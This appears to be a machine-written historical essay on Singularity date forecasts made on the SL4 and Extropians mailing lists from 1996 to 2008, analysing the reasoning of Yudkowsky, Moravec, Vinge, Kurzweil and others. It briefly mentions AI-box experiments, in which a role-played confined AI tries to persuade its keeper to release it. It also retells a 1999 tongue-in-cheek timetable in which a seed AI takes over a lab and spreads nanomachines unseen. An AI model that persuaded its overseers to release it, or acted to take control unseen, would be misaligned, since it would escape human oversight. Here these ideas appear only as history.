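# Forecasts of the Singularity's date on the SL4 mailing list, 2000–2008

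## The list and the dates its members inherited

SL4 was an internet mailing list where, from February 2000, futurists discussed the Singularity, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and what would follow from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, started the list. Its members treated the Singularity as a practical goal, and several gave dates for it. Yudkowsky's dates centred on about 2008 to 2010. Much of the reasoning behind such dates came from essays of the 1990s and from an earlier mailing list, the Extropians list.

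### SL4 and its vocabulary

SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. He thought most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the mailing list of the Extropians, who were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. By this account, the split was meant to let people talk coherently about the most shocking ideas, the biggest of which was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the range of mental work that people do.

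The first SL4 message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* gives "around 2001", which is too late. In July 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list, the institute and the Extropians stayed close. Yudkowsky's February 2002 message *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* announced an online meeting. He signed it as a research fellow of SIAI and thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server. He also warned newcomers that SL4 preferred advanced topics to the basics.

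Other contributors included Rolf Nelson and Wei Dai, who already ran his own list on the idea that all possible worlds exist. Justin Corwin reported on SL4 about his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the standard of argument and, according to the LessWrong Wiki, mostly stopped posting there after failing to teach members Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence. By 2011 former participants were sharing copies of the archive to keep the messages readable.

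The idea of a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own design and so grow from a modest start to superhuman ability, also recurs in the forecasts. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described its development in terms of three quantities: computing power, the efficiency with which the program uses that power, and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent program can rewrite itself to use its computing power more efficiently, which makes it more intelligent again. This process stalls if each gain produces a smaller one, and runs away if each gain produces one at least as large. He guessed that a seed AI would stall for a time below human level, then "snap" upwards past it once it understood its own architecture.

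A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks, while a soft takeoff takes years. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff can therefore give human-level AI and the Singularity nearly the same date.

### Vinge's window

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "Singularity" and gave the best-known range of dates for it. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised "if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

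Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. The first three depend on that improvement. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, nearly the same range as his own forecast. But a minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than others supposed, which would leave the computers of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

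Vinge also expected software to lag behind hardware. He thought writing it would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He still had this doubt in September 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson ran a two-week debate on the Extropians list. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, had invited comments for it from 34 people, including Yudkowsky. In the debate, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that nobody ever learns to manage the complexity of software and no Singularity happens. Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon the Singularity would come and would not defend them.

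### How hardware extrapolation works

The estimate that the 1992 workshop preferred came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who did more than anyone to turn the hardware trend into a date. His method needs three numbers: the brain's computing power *B*, the power *C* of a computer today, and the time *D* that computers take to double in power. The lines cross after log₂(*B*/*C*) doublings, so the date is

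*t* = today + *D* × log₂(*B*/*C*).

The hard part is estimating *B*. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, whose function engineers had already imitated in robot vision. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. He used chess as a check. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec gave no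 independent measurement of that fraction.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) put *C* at a little over 100 MIPS for a 1997 personal computer. The gap is a factor of a million, or twenty doublings. If computing power doubles every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, the gap closes in 2017. If doubling takes eighteen months, it closes in 2027, and if it takes two years, in 2037. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s, for a machine costing about $1,000.

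The forecast date depends on the price of the machine as much as on the doubling time. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and would pass it in about a decade. He set them aside because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what a person can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the calculation for supercomputers in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Using Moravec's figure for the brain, he found that the fastest machines would have the necessary power between 2004 and 2008. With his upper bound of 10¹⁷ operations per second, which came from counting every signal between neurons, he got 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines. Anyone who took the low estimate of the brain's power and assumed that the software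 would be ready could therefore get a date near 2008 from the standard method.

Others doubted that a crossing date could be used to predict AI. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the field's founders, thought that existing computers were already sufficient and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing. He joked that the job needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Hanson challenged Moravec on a different point in an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked why, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of AI, one shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

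Yudkowsky's first dates used the same method. On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky announced a published essay on the Singularity to the Extropians list (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*). The blogger Laurel Papworth later copied out its opening, and in that copy the numbers for computers and brain "match in: 2021" (Papworth, 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*). Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky assumed 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain, 10¹² for current computers and a doubling time of eighteen months (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*). Closing that gap of 10⁵ takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, which puts the match in late 2021.

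He then added his own argument that once AIs do the research, computing power doubles every eighteen months of *their* time, and they think twice as fast after each doubling. The successive doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4½ months and so on, which adds up to three years, at the end of which computing power "goes to infinity". He therefore dated the Singularity itself to "approximately 2025", compared with 2021 for the hardware. If he had used Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain, the same calculation would have given about 2010.

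Yudkowsky did not defend this as a realistic forecast. He called the arguments "totally implausible" in the same message, and two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he told Hanson that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback. He conceded that eighteen-month doublings would not continue forever, but thought the calculation too pessimistic anyway because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought as opposed to its speed.

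### The forecast of a moving forecast

By then he had already found an earlier date by a stranger route. On 5 October 1997 Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, told the Extropians list that the most probable year was 2008, by "my oddest calculating method yet". Between 1980 and 1995, he said, the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020. It had come one year closer for each year that passed. If it went on doing so, the expected date in any year *t* after 1995 would be 2020 − (*t* − 1995), and the Singularity would arrive when the expected date and the current date were the same:

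*t* = 2020 − (*t* − 1995), so 2*t* = 4015 and *t* = 2007.5.

The predicted wait had shrunk from 55 years to 25 over fifteen years, or by two years per year. At that rate, the remaining 25 years would be gone in twelve and a half. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, answered that in his experience the Singularity stays 20 to 30 years in the future, as AI had since the 1950s. He suggested that people can guess at the next ten years of technology but know nothing about what lies beyond twenty, so they safely place dramatic advances in between. He doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035, and he expected chip-makers' progress to stall within ten years. Yudkowsky replied that the early AI predictions were "wild optimism", whereas his own extrapolated from past progress. He rejected the charge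 of choosing a safe distance, asking, "2008? How safe is that?" In response to Finney's doubts about chips, he listed technologies that might replace silicon.

The reply has some force, since a date eleven years off is one that its author can expect to live to see fail. It does nothing for the two data points. Yudkowsky gave them from memory, his books being out on loan, and attributed the figure of 2035 to Moravec in "1980 or thereabouts", or possibly 1984. Moravec's own record does not bear this out. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978, thought human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later set out how his expectations had changed:

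| When Moravec made the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When it would have the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microchips, with an Apollo-scale effort | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
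| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His forecast dates moved about forty years later in the first decade and then hardly changed. They moved partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's capacity and partly because he gave up hope of a crash programme. The trend that Yudkowsky extended needs a forecast of 2035 made in 1980 as its starting point. Even if that forecast exists, the trend is weak evidence because a straight line fits any two points.

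Finney's rule fits the older cases better. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear before 2000, and at the end of the 1970s Moravec's forecast was about twenty years ahead. But Moravec's later dates fit neither man's account. From the mid-1980s they stayed roughly the same as the years passed, as one would hope of a sound forecast.

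A series of forecasts of the same event, preferably by the same people and each with the year it was made, would settle the matter. By 2007 the three predictions would differ widely. If Yudkowsky's extrapolation was right, forecasters that year would expect the Singularity almost immediately. If Finney's was right, they would name a year between 2027 and 2037. If the date had not moved, they would still say 2020.

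### From forecast to plan

In the next two years Yudkowsky's dates came to depend less on hardware and more on what he thought he could do himself. In his September 1998 reply to Hanson, he wrote that with computing power equal to the brain's and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. With much less computing power, it would take perhaps ten. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He gave this reason: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He had no such project, and trend lines cannot confirm or refute a claim about one person's ability.

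A year later he used both ways of dating together. Asked where his figure of 2020 came from, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, explained that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things". He said he would *like* to have it done by 2005. The 2005 date is a target, which a person can aim for without thinking it likely.

The most precise date of the period was a target. On 18 October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) posted his "hoped-for timeline" in *>H: The next 100 months*. In it, little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which was still only a name when he wrote, asks to use "Planetary Computing Day", a monthly event in which people around the world donate spare computer time to charity. On 8 January 2008 a seed AI starts running. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it breaks through its bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself wholesale. By 10 it controls a small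 nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by 11 its molecular machines are spreading unseen through the atmosphere. The Singularity takes place at 2 p.m.

He can hardly have meant the day as a forecast. The thread's subject line probably suggested the year, since a hundred months from October 1999 end in February 2008. Seven weeks earlier he had given 2020 and 2005. The basement laboratory and the hourly timetable are comic touches, but he meant the mechanism seriously. Five hours from breakthrough to Singularity falls within the range of one hour to one year that he had given Hanson. The borrowed computers also match his claim, in the same message to Hanson, that a substantial fraction of the existing internet would be enough.

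## Yudkowsky's dates from 2000 to 2008 and his reasons for them

In January 2000, three months after posting the timetable that ended at 2 p.m. on 8 January 2008, Yudkowsky published a serious plan for the Singularity and announced it on the Extropians list under the heading *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. Over the next two years he gave several more dates, nearly all between 2005 and 2020, and explained why he had moved his forecast seventeen years earlier. These dates come from the Extropians list, his web essay and SIAI. None of the dates whose forum is known comes from SL4, although he may have given others there.

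### A target date set by nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", and added that "this is not the most likely date". He called the plan an interventionist timeline, meaning that he was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it.

He stated his forecasts using a separate measure, "Current Rate No Singularity" time, which is the year a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. On this measure, AI would arrive in 2020, uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040, and nanotechnology in about 2010. By nanotechnology he meant the machines for building things atom by atom that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. He set his target for AI ten to fifteen years earlier than his 2020 forecast because he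 wanted AI to come before nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would be used as a weapon. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected powerful organizations to develop the military uses as fast as they could, then use them for blackmail or attack. Most people on Earth would probably die, and perhaps all life in the Solar System. If nobody intervened, he projected, the world would be destroyed. He thought only a mind smarter than any human's could reliably prevent this, so AI had to exist before nanotechnology did. He put uploading thirty years behind nanotechnology and considered it hard to speed up, while AI was ten years behind and, he thought, easy to invest in.

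He gave probabilities for nanotechnology but not for AI. Starting from Drexler's prediction of 2015, he put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance on 2007 to 2015, with even odds by 2012. After a series of laboratory results and large investments, he moved the even-odds year to 2010 "or earlier". These figures explain why he preferred 2005. If the whole curve moved two years earlier and its tails were equal, there was about a one in six chance of nanotechnology before 2005 and a one in two chance before 2010. An AI project that finished in 2010 would have had only even odds of finishing before nanotechnology arrived.

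The evidence for 2010 was thin. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, which gives his own guess for nanotechnology as "no later than 2010". He cited machines that could produce any DNA sequence and probes that could place single atoms and bond them together. But an instrument that moves one atom at a time is far from being a factory or a weapon. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky admitted that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of how long the software for each would take, and the deadline can't be dated without one. He also found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos".

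Yudkowsky recognized that even a well-founded deadline for AI would not show that AI could be ready in time. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005, and that meeting it was "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous". He therefore also planned for missing it. People could design survival stations in space in advance, or a "brute-force" seed AI to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would use wide searches to compensate for its lack of intelligence. If it worked, the Singularity would come almost as soon as nanotechnology produced those computers.

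### From 2025 to 2008

A year later, in January 2001, Yudkowsky posted a list of opinions he had changed, among them the date of the Singularity, which he had "moved from 2025 to 2008". Jim Fehlinger, a programmer, quoted this on the Extropians list in *What's in store for 2008?* (Fehlinger, 2001) and asked whether the new date depended on a software breakthrough on slightly better computers or a radically new kind of hardware. He said that Yudkowsky's essays had first persuaded him that the Singularity might happen in his lifetime. He expected desktop computers in 2008 to run at 10 gigahertz with gigabytes of memory, and he did not think that would be enough for AI, even if someone could combine all the computers on the planet.

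Yudkowsky replied the same day, 17 January 2001. Fehlinger had joked about his mortgage, and Yudkowsky warned him that "the range still goes up to 2020". But he thought 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that people could safely ignore it. He then gave four reasons for the change.

His main reason was a new belief about his own abilities. He had once imagined the whole human race linking its computers to build the seed AI. Now, he said, he had worked out "how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers linked to work in parallel. A year earlier, in the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had called a true mind "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He had proposed to publish the core of the AI as free software and start an industry around it, selling tools to help programmers write and debug code. Companies and volunteers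 would then do most of the work.

Yudkowsky changed his mind because of his own design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, which led him to mark large parts of the *Plan* obsolete on 1 September 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a note at the head of the *Plan*, he explained that a private team might now build a seed AI in three stages with fewer resources, and that the old plan would remain as a fallback if the problem turned out to be less tractable. In about eight months, he had gone from thinking the job needed an industry to thinking a small team might do it, though nobody had yet written any of the AI. A design can show its author that he knows how to handle some parts of a problem, but it is poor evidence about the parts he has not thought of, which usually turn up during the building.

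### The 200 Hz argument

Yudkowsky's argument about hardware starts from the slowness of neurons, which can fire about 200 times a second. A thought that takes one second can therefore contain at most about 200 steps in sequence, while a processor of 2001 could carry out hundreds of millions. Some calculations are serial because each step needs the result of the one before. Yudkowsky proposed that the brain handles these by using huge numbers of neurons at once to do in one slow step what a fast machine would do in many quick ones. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200 Hz processor, which would also take a massive amount of parallel power. A fast computer would not need this workaround, so he cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude".

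He did not say how many years this was worth, but the method from his earlier forecasts gives an answer. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, a cut by a factor *k* brings the date forward by

1.5 × log₂ *k* years.

For *k* = 1,000 that is 15 years, and for *k* = 10,000 it is 20. Counting back from 2025 gives a range of 2005 to 2010. The midpoint, three and a half orders of magnitude, gives 17.4 years, almost exactly the shift he announced. This is a reconstruction, and the close match may be a coincidence, since Yudkowsky named the cluster plan as his main reason and put the others "in no particular order". Still, the hardware argument alone would have been enough to produce the new date.

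The cut lowers Yudkowsky's old figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. The upper end of that range is Moravec's estimate.

The argument's weak point is the size of the cut, which Yudkowsky did not derive. The ratio of processor speed to neuron speed does not justify it, because that ratio measures the speed of each step, not the number of wasted operations. A cut by a factor of 1,000 requires at least 99.9% of the brain's operations to be workarounds of this kind. But some of the brain's work, such as vision, is clearly parallel. If even 1% of its operations do truly parallel work, the cut cannot exceed a factor of 100, which would bring the date forward by ten years rather than fifteen.

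The lower figure does not fit a small cluster very well either. If speed doubled every year, Moravec's personal computer of 1997 would have reached about 1,600 MIPS in 2001, and a hundred such machines would have performed about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Yudkowsky's reduced estimate is 60 to 600 times higher. If speed doubled every eighteen months after that, a cluster of the same size would reach his estimate between about 2010 and 2015. He could reply that a seed AI starts out less intelligent than a human and so needs less computing power at first. The date would then depend on how well the program improves itself, and he had no measurements of that.

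### Faster nanotechnology and a different question

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. So had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity, to a lesser extent. Faster nanotechnology could supply the hardware for a brute-force seed AI, which would bring the date forward. It would also bring the feared war forward, which makes an early AI more urgent but not more likely. His short answer on the list did not separate these effects.

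His remaining reason was that he had begun to ask a different question. He had earlier wondered how ludicrous it was to think that he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension, but now he asked by what date he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. He was about 21 and could not expect a pension before the 2040s, so any date up to then was enough to answer the old question. To answer the new one, he needed the early part of the range. This change of question would have led him to give an earlier year even if his beliefs had stayed the same, so part of the move from 2025 to 2008 was not a change of forecast. Yudkowsky did not say how large that part was.

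### Atkins asks for the plans

Samantha Atkins, another member of the Extropians list, challenged the post the next day. She asked where he had written up his method and where the plans for development, funding and staff were. She wrote that she was hearing extravagant claims for "one of the grandest projects of all time" and not much substance. She called the 200 Hz argument an interesting theory and asked for evidence and, if possible, peer review.

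Yudkowsky answered, "I said I thought I knew how to do it." He had not claimed to have written it down, raised the money or hired anyone, all of which, he said, takes time. He said only that he was visibly closer to the first line of code than he had been a couple of years before. He invited Atkins to submit the 200 Hz argument to a journal for peer review herself if she liked. He said his own responsibility was to pick what seemed the best argument and make his best guess from it.

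He also told her that SIAI would next get tax-exempt status, and that he would work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it. The institute would then raise money, find and hire "highly intelligent engineers", and begin programming. SIAI completed the first step within three months. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that it began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, after receiving its tax-exempt status. But he gave no duration for any step, and his list ended with the start of programming, so nobody could work out from it how many of the seven years left until 2008 would go to programming.

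Atkins had found the real difficulty with Yudkowsky's main reason, which was that only Yudkowsky could judge whether he knew how to build a mind, whereas anyone on the list could check a claim about neurons or the price of computers. In his reply, Yudkowsky reasonably defended having a best guess, but he gave other people no grounds for sharing it.

### Targets and guesses

In 2001 SIAI published a forecast that its final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It described the timescale as only a guess and "heavily contingent on funding levels". Garfinkel quotes the forecast as an example of a failed prediction. The forecast was only about SIAI's own project, while the date Yudkowsky had given Fehlinger was for the Singularity, whoever brought it about. The two nearly coincide because Yudkowsky expected his own project to bring about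 the Singularity.

In January 2002 a correspondent on the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky whether he still predicted a hard takeoff in 2006. The correspondent had searched the archive and believed that Yudkowsky's range a year earlier had been 2008 to 2025, which conflated his new date with the one he had abandoned. Yudkowsky did not recall predicting 2006. "Currently it's 2005-2020, with the more likely range being 2008-2015," he wrote on 22 January. During 2001 his expected year, 2008, had become the start of his likely range, the reverse of the trend he had extrapolated in 1997.

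On another occasion Yudkowsky denied making forecasts at all: "I do not 'project' when the Singularity will occur." Instead he had a "target date". He wanted the Singularity to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving that with $100 million a year. SIAI hoped to finish "in 2008 or so". The statement later circulated without its date, but the mention of SIAI's hopes suggests he wrote it in 2000 or soon after. The $100 million a year is about a thousand times the yearly budget he had proposed in the *Plan*, where he wanted $300,000 to fund the first programming work for three years.

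| When | Where | Date given | What kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | 2020 | Forecast for AI if nobody speeds it up |
| January 2001 | Extropians list | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Forecast, partly a date to plan by |
| 2001 | SIAI | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast for SIAI's own AI, depending on funding |
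| Probably 2000 or soon after | Forum unknown | 2005 with $100 million a year; "2008 or so" for SIAI | Targets |
| January 2002 | Extropians list | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

Where Yudkowsky gives 2005 alone, it is a target and should not be counted as a failed prediction. His promise to try for 2005 with $100 million a year could fail only if he got the money and the AI was not built by then. But his denial goes too far, because he also made forecasts. He had written to Fehlinger of the "expected Singularity", and in 2002 he gave a range of dates and a likelier range within it, without mentioning funding or targets.

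### How he stopped giving dates

Some years later he explained how he had chosen the wider range. "A few years back I would have said 2005 to 2020," he wrote. His "real guess" had been 2008 to 2015, and he had moved both ends outward until the Singularity did not seem very likely to fall outside them. He gave the same two ranges in his message of January 2002, so the remark probably refers to that message or others from the same time. Readers later quoted the remark, again without giving a date or forum, in an argument over whether he had ever predicted 2005.

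By this account, 2005 was the early end of a margin for error around his best guess. The best guess was itself a range, starting in 2008, and the margin extended five years past its end. He gave no probability for either range, and "not very likely" could mean one chance in five or one in fifty. People who widen a best guess until it feels safe also tend to stop too soon, because the original guess still influences them. He had done better with nanotechnology, where he gave a percentage for each range.

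On SL4, Yudkowsky wrote about the order of the steps in building a seed AI and what made the work hard. His August 2001 message *Milestones for GISAI* divides the work into three stages. First, the AI reaches general intelligence but modifies itself only in unintelligent ways. Then it begins to use that intelligence, and an understanding of its own design, to modify itself. Once it has rewritten itself in machine code of its own making, the remaining work becomes more like teaching than programming, and what comes next "is essentially the Singularity".

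By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky had a principle against the kind of estimate he had given Fehlinger. Justin Corwin had posted an essay to SL4 on the economic effects of AI, arguing that a few people without money would not solve the problem quickly. Yudkowsky replied on 29 December that he had learned "the hard way" that you cannot say how difficult a problem is unless you know exactly how to solve it. Someone baffled by a problem cannot estimate how many people it will take to solve or, by the same rule, claim that the solution is seven years away. In 2001 he had believed he met this condition, because he thought he knew how to build a seed AI.

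He no longer thought so, because his goal had changed. He now wanted a Friendly AI, one that would reliably be good for humanity, and had concluded that nobody would build one by accident. Its builders could use only methods whose workings they understood, within a complete theory. He wrote that he yearned for the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He gave no forecast date in this message, but he complained that academics use up all their daring on the idea of human-level AI within thirty years and have none left for ideas such as self-improving AI within ten years (by 2014) or transhuman intelligence within twenty (by 2024). He thought people should be able to consider these possibilities, but did not say how likely he found them.

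He still claimed that Friendly AI is harder than AI. This seems to break his own rule, since he could not yet build either, but it can be defended because anyone who builds a Friendly AI has also built an AI, so Friendly AI cannot be the easier one. The claim also gave him a new deadline. In 2000 he had been working towards an early date for AI, which he wanted to arrive before nanotechnology. Now he saw an early date as the danger, because someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff.

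## What other members expected, and the dispute over predicting at all

The handful of dates that SL4 members other than Yudkowsky gave for the Singularity come mostly from talks and articles outside the list, and are too few to show what the list as a whole believed. Members also disagreed about how soon the Singularity would follow the first human-level AI, and some doubted that anyone could usefully predict its date.

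### Dates from other members

On 20 January 2003, in the SL4 thread *Dating TEOTWAWKI* (short for "the end of the world as we know it"), Dani Eder predicted the Singularity for 2015 to 2030. He based this on economics. He expected it about seven years after computers became cheaper than people for general design work, the seven years being the time needed to put the machines to use. He valued a computer that did a design engineer's work around the clock at about $3 million, and put the brain's power at 100 to 100,000 teraflops, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The computer is then worth buying once a teraflop costs between

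$3,000,000 / 100 = $30,000 and $3,000,000 / 100,000 = $30.

Eder thought those prices were 5 to 20 years away.

Moravec had predicted that AI would arrive when a $1,000 computer matched the brain's power. Eder improved on this by working out the price at which somebody would buy such a machine. But his low and high estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, which take 15 years at eighteen months each. That is the whole width of his forecast, so he allowed for uncertainty about the brain but not about the software.

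Michael LaTorra replied the same day that the approach seemed reasonable but the inputs were too uncertain to pin down a date. For example, the next machines might raise productivity sooner than personal computers had. He pointed to work by John Koza and colleagues, who had used programs that evolve by mutation and selection to reproduce 15 patented inventions in electronics. Earlier productivity gains would not change the forecast much, and the estimate of the brain matters more. Dropping the seven years altogether gives 2008 to 2023.

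AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1993 forecast of 2035, based on hardware trends and human population growth, by an Eder who is probably the same man. If he is, his date moved 5 to 20 years earlier in ten years. Yudkowsky's 1997 rule, that the expected date moves one year earlier each year, would have given 2025. That falls within Eder's new range, but the range is wide enough to include many other years.

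Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, who each ran a company trying to build AGI, gave earlier dates outside SL4. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit, which SIAI hosted, he said he had seven years left (The New Atlantis, 2009). Both statements imply 2016. But the original ten years came with the condition "if we really tried", and in 2009 he was still asking for money and programmers. Like Yudkowsky's date of 2005, his date was closer to a target than a forecast.

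Voss (2006) predicted, without any such condition, that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. Writing in an online journal of Terasem, a transhumanist organization, he said that his own company projected three to six years, or 2009 to 2012, and that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented". In 2007 he said less than ten years and probably less than five. According to AI Impacts, his reason was that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Even if he was right about the other researchers, that does not show that he had found a shortcut.

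Some people in these circles gave still earlier dates, and others laughed at them. Yudkowsky named Dan Clemmensen as the only person he knew of who predicted the Singularity for 2006, in an exchange that Smigrodzki (2002) quoted on the Extropians list in *When Singularity?*. That June the Extropians discussed Ian Pearson, a British futurologist who said he had a prototype design for a machine 50,000 million times smarter than the human brain, with a target date of 2010. Eugen Leitl, who also posted on SL4, replied, "Uh-oh. Another 'I can build a brainnnnn!' type." SIAI had also named 2010 as a probable year for its own AI.

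SL4 members also saw much later dates. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), posted to the list in September 2008, includes a forwarded press release in which Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, expected the gap between humans and machines to close by 2050.

### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI more than a decade before the Singularity. In an online conversation with Vinge, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), he predicted that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a human, and would then far surpass human intelligence. He placed the Singularity, when technology would appear to "tear the fabric of human understanding", around the mid-2040s.

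Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how Kurzweil reconciled the two dates, giving the second as 2040. Kurzweil answered that one machine passing the test would not transform history at once. People would have to make many more such machines, which would have to evolve into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology, and this would "take a bit longer".

Four days after the chat, Yudkowsky (2002) told SL4 in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that he found this bizarre. He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had replied that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean the ordinary progress of technology. He wrote that Kurzweil expected industry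 to produce superhuman minds as one more product and then continue at the same pace.

Part of the dispute was over what "Singularity" meant. Kurzweil (2001) gave his dates in *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who he thought had misstated them. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. He placed the Singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050 because he defined it as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence. SL4 members dated it from the first smarter-than-human mind. Kurzweil's definition allows for a gap between the software and the Singularity, but he still had to explain why it would last more than a decade.

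He gave a calculation in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. One year's new machines therefore perform

(10¹² / 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations per second,

which is Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, and a year's production is a billion times as powerful as humanity. Kurzweil judged that only this second level would be profound enough to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint three years before the book came out.

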